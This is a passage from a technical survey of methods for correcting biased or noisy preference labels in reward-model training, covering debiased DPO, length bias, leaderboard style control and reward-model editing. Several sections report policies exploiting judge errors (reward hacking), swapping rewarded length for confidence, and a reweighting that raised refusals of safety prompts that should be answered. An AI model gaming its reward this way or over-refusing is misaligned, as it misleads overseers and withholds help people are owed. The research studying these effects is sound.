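*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between actions. It proves that an observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether the user has a cognitive bias or faces different conditions. Withholding the reward for one action several times in a row can reveal a bias that depends on the user's changing beliefs. However, this test can fail for a static bias, which is closer to a rater's constant preference for long or confident answers.

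### Labels that trained reward models reject

A common way to find wrong labels is to train reward models on the dataset and look for labels that contradict the models' scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of training pairs, meaning that the response the rater had rejected scored higher on average.

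Many of these labels seem to be wrong. On a validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the 500 labels with the lowest averages, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Reward models trained only on the training pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and flipping those pairs' labels improved the models.

The method works for isolated mistakes because the models have learned the correct pattern from other pairs. But a bias that affects most of the dataset is part of the pattern they learn. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model exploits surface cues that actually predict the chosen response. Ten models trained on the same labels will learn the same cues, so their vote is no more reliable than a single model's.

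Suppose, in the example of confident answers, that the reward models score responses only on confidence. Raters chose the confident response in 600 of 1,000 pairs, so the models favour confidence and reject the other 400 labels, 360 of which are correct. Of the 600 labels the models accept, 240 are wrong. Flipping every rejected label would leave all 1,000 labels in favour of confidence and reduce the share of correct labels from 72% to 40%. Real reward models also detect other aspects of quality, so flipping would do less damage, but the labels most likely to be wrongly flipped are still those of raters who resisted the bias.

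*Patterning in Practice* uses outside information to avoid this. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on different parts of the RM-Bench benchmark, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model.

Estimates of the overall share of wrong labels have a similar weakness. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. The tool flagged 1% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 4% in HelpSteer, 6% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5% to 20% as the usual range for annotation noise.

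These percentages reflect how hard the labels are to predict as well as how often they are wrong. A high percentage may come from raters with different tastes. A low percentage in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, could mean the labeller was accurate or consistently biased. Pan and colleagues nevertheless take the low percentages in three of the datasets as support for using those datasets as ground truth.

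Pan and colleagues then flipped some labels in those datasets and trained a reward model without the labels that were inconsistent with those of similar responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model's mean squared error on the original test labels was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow the same systematic patterns as correct labels.

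A method designed for uniform flips can fail even when the errors have no consistent direction. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between pairs of movements and tested RIME, an algorithm that filters or flips labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. With 30% of labels flipped at random, a simulated running robot had an average return of 473. When the same share of labels was flipped, but on the pairs where the reward model was least certain, the return was 182. In most of the tests, at least one algorithm with no explicit denoising did better than RIME.

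Some label errors that depend on features do less harm than random ones. In one study, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, yet the controller trained on its labels did far better than one trained on labels with the same share of random flips. Most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the choice made little difference. The study's general model of label errors assumes that swapping the two movements in a pair leaves the chance of a flip unchanged, so it does not cover raters who favour one kind of response.

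### Weighting choices by how biased they look

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in outside information by asking an AI model whether a rater's choice looks biased. This detector gives the choice a score D between 0 and 1, which determines the pair's weight:

w = σ( k·(θ − D) )

The reward model then minimises −log σ( w·[ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] ), so a choice with a small w has little influence. In the larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4. Scores of 0.3 and 0.5 then give weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the formula almost fully keeps the first choice and almost fully discards the second.

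The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke known biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They paired the correct answer to each question with the answer that the bias predicts. To simulate biased raters, they included four copies of each pair and marked the biased answer as preferred in three of them. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer.

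| | CogBias (2,900 test questions) | BRU (21 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with fixed or random weights | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with the detector's weights | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With equal weights, the three biased choices outweigh the correct one, and the model learns to give the biased answer almost every time. The detector reverses this if it gives each biased choice less than a third of the weight of a correct one. On BRU, the model did only slightly better than before training, and with 21 test questions that gain could be due to chance. Its gain over the equally weighted models was much clearer.

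The detector's output has to depend on which answer the rater chose. In a further test on BRU, Horter and colleagues based the weight only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. The model then gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with equal weights. A weight that is the same for both possible choices cannot change which one wins the vote. The flip probability in flipping-aware DPO has the same limitation as long as it stays below one half.

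For CogBias, the detector was a small model that sometimes rated the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify the biases where this happened, then reversed the detector's scores for them. These 580 reference labels (20 for each of 29 biases) act as a small validation subsample for the detector. Twenty examples can show whether a fairly good detector's scores need reversing, but they give only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If it is right on 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

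After this adjustment, the detector identified the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs. The benefit depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. For all 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the language model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with equal weights. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

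Flipped labels would be harder to estimate in ordinary preference data. Each pair in these experiments had one correct and one biased answer, so finding the biased answer was the same as finding the wrong one. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the detector for BRU, did this correctly in 98% of pairs, and a developer with such an accurate detector could use its judgments as labels. In real pairs, both answers may be confident, or the longer one may be better. The detector may also share the raters' bias, which Horter and colleagues' robustness check did not test because it only added random noise to the detector's scores.

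### Error rates from known answers

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) allow false positives and false negatives to have different rates, which flipping-aware DPO does not. They train language models on problems with known answers, using a reward model that marks each response right or wrong. To estimate the reward model's error rates, they take 20% of the dataset and corrupt half of the correct answers. This 20% serves as a validation subsample, but the artificially corrupted answers may be easier or harder to spot than the language model's own mistakes.

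They then correct each mark with the Rogan–Gladen formula. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. With the correction, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.5% to 59.2%.

The gain may come from larger differences in reward rather than from removing bias. As in the earlier experiment with computer-use agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates multiplies all differences in reward by the same factor, here 1/(0.98 + 0.608 − 1) = 1.7. This has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several answers to the same problem by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The division would cancel the correction, so this experiment used a version without it.

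A simulation with deliberately added errors also suggests that stronger optimisation explains some of the improvement. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the same language model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with error-free ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Training on uncorrected rewards multiplied by the same number would test whether stronger optimisation is responsible.

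## Training on AI labels corrected with a human-labelled subsample

Distinguishing a bias from a real preference takes more than preference labels alone, but it can be done with human labels for some of the same pairs. The drug trial analysis used maximum likelihood to model the errors in the other patients' labels, based on the validated patients. Debiased training instead computes the training loss on plentiful AI labels and subtracts an estimate of the bias in that loss, so it doesn't need an error model. It estimates the bias from pairs that both people and the AI have labelled.

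*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate images.

### The corrected loss

Let y be 1 if a person prefers the first response in a pair and 0 if they prefer the second. Let y* be the AI's label for the same pair, which can also be a score between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the first response being preferred, the DPO loss for a label y is

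ℓ(y) = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

The corrected loss is

average of ℓ(y*) over all pairs − average of [ ℓ(y*) − ℓ(y) ] over the human-labelled pairs

To see why this works, write E for the average over the whole population of pairs. The first part has the expected value E[ℓ(y*)]. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same population, the second part has the expected value E[ℓ(y*)] − E[ℓ(y)]. Subtracting gives

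E[ℓ(y*)] − ( E[ℓ(y*)] − E[ℓ(y)] ) = E[ℓ(y)]

This is the loss the developer would expect if people had labelled every pair. The AI's errors cancel out, even if they are directional.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the more confident response in 60% of 1,000 pairs, while people would prefer it in 40%. People label a random sample of 200 pairs. In this sample, the AI chooses the confident response 61% of the time and people choose it 42% of the time. For a reward model that looks only at confidence, the corrected loss is lowest at a choice rate of 60% − (61% − 42%) = 41%, which is also the prediction-powered inference estimate of the rate. The learned log-odds of choosing the confident response are −0.36, so the model favours the less confident response, as people do.

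The developer did not have to know that confidence was the problem. The correction works for any feature the policy can detect, if enough human-labelled pairs contain it.

### Which human labels will do

The proof assumes random selection, but known selection probabilities are enough. Let e be the chance that a pair gets a human label, and let R be 1 if it got one and 0 if it did not. The general form of the corrected loss is

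average over all pairs of { ℓ(y*) + (R/e)·[ ℓ(y) − ℓ(y*) ] }

Dividing by e makes each human-labelled pair also represent similar pairs that people did not label. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses the same formula to evaluate how well a judge picks the best of several responses. Reducing the labelled share of 5,000 prompts from 100% to 10% widened the 95% interval from 4 percentage points to 12.

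Statisticians developed this kind of formula for missing data, which here means the human labels that nobody collected. They call it doubly robust because only one of two conditions has to hold. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected loss is correct if the selection weights are correct, or if the AI's labels give the right average loss for every kind of pair. A biased AI judge fails the second condition, so a developer worried about bias has to get the weights right.

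The human labels may come from an older dataset, whose responses a different model wrote. Xia and colleagues then multiply each human-labelled pair's correction by a density ratio:

w = [ P_new(response 1)/P_old(response 1) ] · [ P_new(response 2)/P_old(response 2) ]

P_new is a response's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, and P_old is its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. For example, suppose pairs of long answers make up 80% of the AI-labelled data but only 40% of the human-labelled data, and the judge's choice rate is 30 percentage points too high on these pairs and correct on all others. Without weights, the estimated bias is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, while the true bias is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. Giving the long pairs a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 corrects the estimate.

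Exact density ratios account for every feature of the text, including unrecorded ones such as how convincing a piece of fabricated evidence is. But the ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the old model does, the response's ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few pairs with ratios this large can dominate the correction.

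The method also requires overlap: the old model must have had a reasonable chance of writing whatever the new one writes. If the new model has learned a kind of misleading argument that the old one never produced, reweighting cannot make up for the missing human labels. The ratios also do not correct for differences in prompts, so the two datasets need a similar mix of them.

Finally, the judge must not have been trained on the same human labels. A judge that has memorised them matches the human label on every human-labelled pair, so the estimated bias is zero however often the judge is wrong elsewhere. Pham and colleagues warn that this can happen when the model being trained supplies its own AI labels.

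### Training targets outside the range of probabilities

Because ℓ is linear in the label, the corrected loss is the same as an ordinary loss with altered labels. Pham and colleagues show that a pair without a human label keeps the AI's label as its target, while a pair with one gets

target = y* + (y − y*)/e

If people label 200 of 1,000 pairs, chosen at random, e is 0.2. Suppose the AI gives the first response in one of these 200 pairs a score of 0.8, but the person prefers the second, so y = 0. The training target is then 0.8 − 0.8/0.2 = −3.2. If the person prefers the first response, y = 1 and the target is 0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.8.

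Some targets fall outside the range of possible probabilities, but the targets average out correctly. Suppose the AI gives a score of 0.8 to all 1,000 pairs, while people prefer the first response half the time. Then 800 pairs have a target of 0.8, 100 have 1.8 and 100 have −3.2. The average is 0.5, which matches the rate at which people prefer the first response.

A network that treats these pairs alike will learn their average target, but a flexible one can fit each pair separately. If Δ is the difference between the two implied rewards, the loss for a target t is log(1 + e^Δ) − t·Δ. This loss never falls below zero when t is between 0 and 1. When t = −3.2, it falls without limit as Δ becomes more negative, and its gradient stays above 3.2 in size, whereas an ordinary label's gradient is at most 1 and shrinks as the network learns the label. Training can therefore keep lowering the corrected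 loss by memorising the human-labelled pairs and pushing their scores to extremes. If humans labelled 1% of pairs instead of 20%, the target of −3.2 would become −79.2.

Other training methods that subtract losses have also overfitted. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) describes an image classifier trained on 100 labelled examples of one class and 59,900 unlabelled images. Its unbiased training loss fell below zero while its loss on test images rose. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) found that this overfitting was worse in flexible models such as deep networks.

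One remedy is to stop the total loss from going below zero. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (2025) does this by replacing negative values with zero or with their absolute value. Zhu and colleagues, who also found training directly on the corrected loss unstable, phase in the correction and apply it at full strength only in the last pass through the data. A developer can also limit how far apart two implied rewards may move, or stop training early. All of these methods reduce the damage but add some bias.

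### What the AI labels add

Training on the human labels alone also gives an unbiased loss, and it needs no correction. The AI labels are worth including only if they make the result more precise. To control their influence, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't fear the unlabelled*, use an adjustable weight λ, as PPI++ does for a rate. For preference labels, their loss becomes

average of ℓ(y) on human-labelled pairs + λ·[ average of ℓ(y*) on the other pairs − average of ℓ(y*) on human-labelled pairs ]

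With random selection this is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to the share of pairs without human labels, here 0.8, gives the corrected loss described above. At the best λ, the variance of the loss is

(1 − u·ρ²) × the variance with human labels alone

where u is the share of pairs without human labels and ρ is the correlation between ℓ(y) and ℓ(y*).

Suppose the AI judge that prefers confident responses in 60% of pairs has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. For the reward model that looks only at confidence, ρ is then 0.5 and the best λ is 0.4. The variance falls by 20%, so the 800 extra AI labels reduce it as much as 50 extra human labels would. The full correction, λ = 0.8, removes the judge's bias but gives the same variance as using the human labels alone.

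A smaller λ also makes the targets less extreme. At λ = 0.4, the target of −3.2 becomes −0.53. But the best λ is hard to find. Schmutz and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they tried to estimate it from a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) instead adjusts λ during training to reduce the variance of the gradients.

When labels are less scarce, an uncorrected mixture can do better than the corrected loss. Zhu and colleagues trained systems to detect objects for driverless cars. With one-sixteenth of the labels, the average precision was 12.3% with the corrected loss, 11.6% with an uncorrected mixture and 11.2% with the real labels alone. With a quarter of the labels, it was 28.4% with the mixture, 27.5% with the corrected loss and 25.7% with the real labels alone. Here the correction evidently added enough noise to outweigh the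 benefit of removing the bias.

### Language models and random flips

To test debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues started with preference datasets whose labels they treated as true. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI annotator, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat a fixed comparison response. The last row uses real AI labels instead of random flips.

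| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected loss | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The "true" labels for the film reviews came from GPT-4o-mini, while those for the summaries and for the first dialogue test came from people.

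The corrected loss did much better than the mixture in all three tests with random flips, but these tests give little evidence of how well it corrects bias. Every label had the same chance of being wrong, so the errors were nondifferential. The tests did not include the kind of error that makes a human-labelled subsample necessary, such as a judge's bias towards confident or long answers.

The experiments also did not include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels, which might have done as well as the corrected one. When 40% of labels flip at random and people choose each response about half the time, the correlation between true and noisy labels is 0.2. By the variance formula above, even the best λ would reduce the variance by only 3%, while λ = 0.8 would increase it by about 50%.

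Xia and colleagues' theory also suggests that the correction is most useful when the AI already agrees closely with people. Their upper bound on how much reward the trained policy loses contains a term proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the AI disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% halves this term, as does collecting four times as many human labels.

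The test with a weak AI annotator is more realistic. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, labelled the pairs, and the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for human labellers. The two disagreed on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% error rate in the other tests. The corrected loss closed about 60% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on all-true labels, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random flips. The type of error may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two tests also used different responses and different AI judges. Qwen3-30B both supplied the true labels and judged the results, which would hide any bias of its own.

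Xia and colleagues also correct identity preference optimisation (IPO), which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. IPO trains the policy to maximise the probability that people prefer its response to the starting policy's response. In their version, an AI judge estimates this probability on new responses at every training step. The debiased variant, DIPO, subtracts the judge's average error on human-labelled pairs, weighting those pairs by density ratios so that they resemble the policy's current responses. The ratios change as the policy does, so DIPO limits how large or small they can get. If the model that generated the human-labelled responses is known only approximately, the remaining bias depends mainly on the product of the error in the judge's labels and the error in the ratios, so it is small when both errors are small.

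On film reviews, DIPO raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, while training on all true labels gave 96.4%. An existing version of IPO that trains on a fixed dataset reached 86.8% without the correction and did slightly better than DIPO on summaries. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate of the win probability is more precise than one from human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the judge's preferences approach people's as the data grow, which isn't true of a judge that is wrong at random 40% of the time.

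### Image models and real AI annotators

Pham and colleagues compared their method with training on human labels alone. They used 5,000 pairs of images with human preferences, kept the human labels for a quarter of them and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones on about 80% of pairs. The table gives the results for two image generators on PickScore, an automatic measure that predicts which images people prefer.

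| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected loss matched training on four times as many human labels. Scores varied by only about 0.01 between 15 test runs with different random seeds, although separately trained models may differ by more. The differences were much smaller on a second dataset, but there was little to gain there, since the older generator got the same PickScore with 5,000 human labels as with 1,250.

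Results with AI labels from CLIP, an older image model, make it less clear where the improvement comes from. CLIP's labels matched human labels on only about 50% of pairs, which is no better than chance, so they should have added nothing to the human labels. That was true for the newer generator, but for the older one the corrected loss scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. CLIP's labels may have been informative on some kinds of pair, or the enlarged training targets may have helped by strengthening the updates.

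In the other test, Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with the human labels and flipped 20% of them at random, to match Qwen's accuracy. On the older generator, the corrected loss scored 21.72, above the uncorrected mixture (21.49) and three methods designed for noisy labels, but below the 1,250 human labels alone (21.76). A language-model experiment with twice as many random flips and no human-labels-only baseline is therefore weak evidence that the AI labels helped.

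### Which pairs to send to people

Random selection uses many human labels on pairs that the AI already labels correctly. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to find the pairs it gets wrong. They have GPT-4o label every pair, train a reward model on the labels, and rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the response GPT-4o preferred than the other one. They reverse the labels at the bottom of the ranking and have people label the pairs just above those. The next reward model trains on several copies of each human label, along with AI labels that were consistent with the previous reward model's scores. After a few rounds, the latest reward model relabels the whole dataset.

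RLTHF raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs, because RLTHF also repeated the human labels and dropped doubtful AI ones, while the random baseline only mixed human and AI labels. In a test on HH-RLHF with a weaker AI labeller, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with those two steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

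The ground truth is a bigger problem. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the result as the correct human labels in every experiment. This guarantees that a reward model can predict the labels, which favours a method that uses reward models to find mistakes. The flipping could also have changed correct labels from raters who resisted a shared bias, as in the earlier example of confident answers. A policy trained on the flipped labels won more often than one trained on the originals, but the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

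A developer can combine targeted selection with the corrected loss only if they record each pair's chance of selection. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs are hard. The AI's choice rate is 40 points too high on the hard pairs and 5 points too high on the easy ones, so the overall bias is 12 points. If people labelled only the hard pairs, the estimated bias would be 40 points, and the correction would be far too large.

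If the developer instead selects each hard pair with probability 0.6 and each easy one with probability 0.1, people label about 120 hard pairs and 80 easy ones. The unweighted average bias among these is 26 points. Dividing each pair's contribution by its selection probability brings the estimate back to 12 points, but it also makes the target more extreme whenever a person overrules the AI on an easy pair. If the AI score is 0.8, the target is −7.2 for an easy pair and −0.53 for a hard one.

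Weighting cannot correct errors in pairs that have no chance of being selected for human labelling. RLTHF sends people almost none of the pairs on which the reward model strongly agrees with the AI's label, apart from an initial check of less than 0.1% of the data. If the AI consistently prefers confident answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and many of the wrong labels are in the pairs that people rarely check.

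A random sample may also contain too few examples of an error that becomes common when the developer optimises a policy against the corrected judge. Suppose 1% of a model's responses exploit an error in the judge that raises their reward by 1. A random sample of 200 will contain about two of them, too few to measure the error. At optimisation strength 5, training would multiply the odds of such a response by e⁵, or about 148, and raise its share from 1% to 60%. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) therefore takes the later optimisation into account when choosing responses for human labelling, a method it calls envelope sampling. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, recalibrating the judge on these responses reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, whereas recalibrating it on ordinary responses from the starting model did not.

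### Correcting towards human preference

Debiased training makes the AI's labels agree on average with the human labels, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose the confident response is truly better in 40% of pairs, a careful AI judge prefers it in 42%, and hurried crowdworkers prefer it in 60%. The correction treats the 18-point difference as the AI's bias and raises the learned rate to 60%. The learned log-odds of preferring the confident response rise from −0.32, which is close to the true value of −0.41, to +0.41.

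Pham and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their image data. People tended to favour photorealistic images, even when the prompt asked for a painting, and often overlooked missing details. Qwen followed the requested style more closely but often failed to connect terms such as "8k" with realism. Where people ignored the prompt, correcting the AI labels towards the human ones trains the image generator to ignore it too.

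A developer who wants accurate answers rather than popular ones needs experts to label the subsample. Having experts label a few hundred or a few thousand pairs costs less than having them label a whole dataset.

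## How much of the preference for longer answers is error

Debiased training needs reference labels, which are usually missing for length. An answer key can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether its extra text is useful. That text may contain a helpful example or only repetition, so raters who prefer longer answers may be partly right and partly wrong. Ordinary preference labels cannot separate the two parts, because raters may choose a longer answer either because they are biased toward length or because the extra text makes the answer better.

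Raters tend to choose the longer answer. *Patterning in Practice* cites 2024 figures showing that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. The average difference in length can be small. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

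*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena where voters went against their usual preference for longer answers. In each pair, the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting. The models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. They clearly favoured the longer answers, but they were not necessarily wrong, because selecting votes this way also collects cases where a hurried voter rejected a better long answer.

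Some newer reward models are biased against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that judges only correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. An older model did so more often when the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did so less often.

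### Adjusting leaderboards for length

Chatbot Arena ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each model a strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a version called style control, which adds terms for the style of the two answers. With length alone, it is

log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ·z

where z is a normalised version of (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the strengths and style coefficients together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

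The length coefficient was 0.249, and the formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If z is in standard deviations, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model about 56% of the time. Style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable up to July 2025. Style control has since become the leaderboard's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for length and formatting, as well as loading time.

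AlpacaEval uses an AI judge in place of voters. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ·tanh(length difference/its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The corrected win rate comes from setting the length difference to zero and recalculating the model's chance of winning on each instruction. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

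Length control made the benchmark harder to game. When the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers varied between 22.9% and 64.3% without length control, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% with it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that improvement (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's rankings did not yet adjust for length, so a closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured long answers more than the voters did. It does not show whether the voters favoured them too much.

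Both regressions remove the whole fitted effect of length, though LMSYS acknowledges that part of this effect may reflect quality. For example, explaining each step of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### Editing and retraining reward models

To stop a policy from learning to write too much, developers have to change the reward, not just correct a ranking as they would for a leaderboard. Recent methods do this in three ways.

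Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's internal state. They average the internal states for padded correct solutions, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding. They then replace each internal state h with

h − (p·h)·p

before the final layer turns it into a score. The reward model needs no retraining. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In newer models that had penalised padding, the edit gave long answers slightly more reward. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

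BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes only the weights of the reward model's final layer. It first learns to recognise seven attributes (including length, formatting and confidence) in the model's internal state, using natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, it prepares an edit that makes the score depend less on that attribute. The edit is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on existing preference labels by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, BiasReducer applies the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores there.

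The edit raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 percentage points on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, 18.0 on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. A small language model wrote 274 words per answer before reinforcement learning, 331 after training with one of the original reward models and 285 after training with the edited version. An AI judge rated the quality of its answers at 4.29 out of 10 after training with the original reward model and 4.53 after training with the edited one.

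The largest of these gains is the hardest to interpret because voters preferred the shorter answer in all 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test can't show whether a correction against length has gone too far. BiasReducer also selects its edits without using data on which answers people preferred, so it finds attributes that strongly affect the reward whether or not they should.

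The RM-Bench benchmark presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs, and the right answer does in Easy pairs. *Patterning in Practice* reweights the training pairs and retrains the reward model, using weights that should raise its accuracy on Hard pairs and lower it on Easy ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

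The worst side effect was a fall of 44 percentage points in accuracy on Easy pairs with safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which raters had rejected a short refusal in favour of a response at least twice as long. The preferred response in these pairs was longer because it answered the question, but the method had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Restoring their normal weight reduced the fall to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

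### What each method counts as bias

| Method | Part of the preference for length that it removes |
|---|---|
| Style control and length-controlled AlpacaEval | The whole fitted effect of length |
| Removing a direction | The effect of padding a correct answer |
| BiasReducer | As much as possible with little loss of accuracy on existing labels |
| Reweighting | As much as the chosen balance of Hard and Easy accuracy requires |

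Padding comes closest to defining the error directly, because it changes an answer's length but not its correctness. But this definition comes from mathematics problems. In an answer about a medical symptom, the extra sentences might contain the most important warning. BiasReducer's limit depends on the existing labels, which may contain the same preference for length. If they do, a correct edit could lower accuracy on those labels, and the method would stop too early.

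Removing too much of the preference for length can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The language model had evidently replaced one rewarded feature, length, with another, confidence. Fein and colleagues had found that the reward model in this experiment gave lower scores to correct solutions when they were padded, so it may not have needed a length penalty.

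Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained policy will write different answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. BiasReducer's edited reward reduced both verbosity and sycophancy in two policies, but the published results do not include confidence or correctness.

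### Assuming an error rate and varying it

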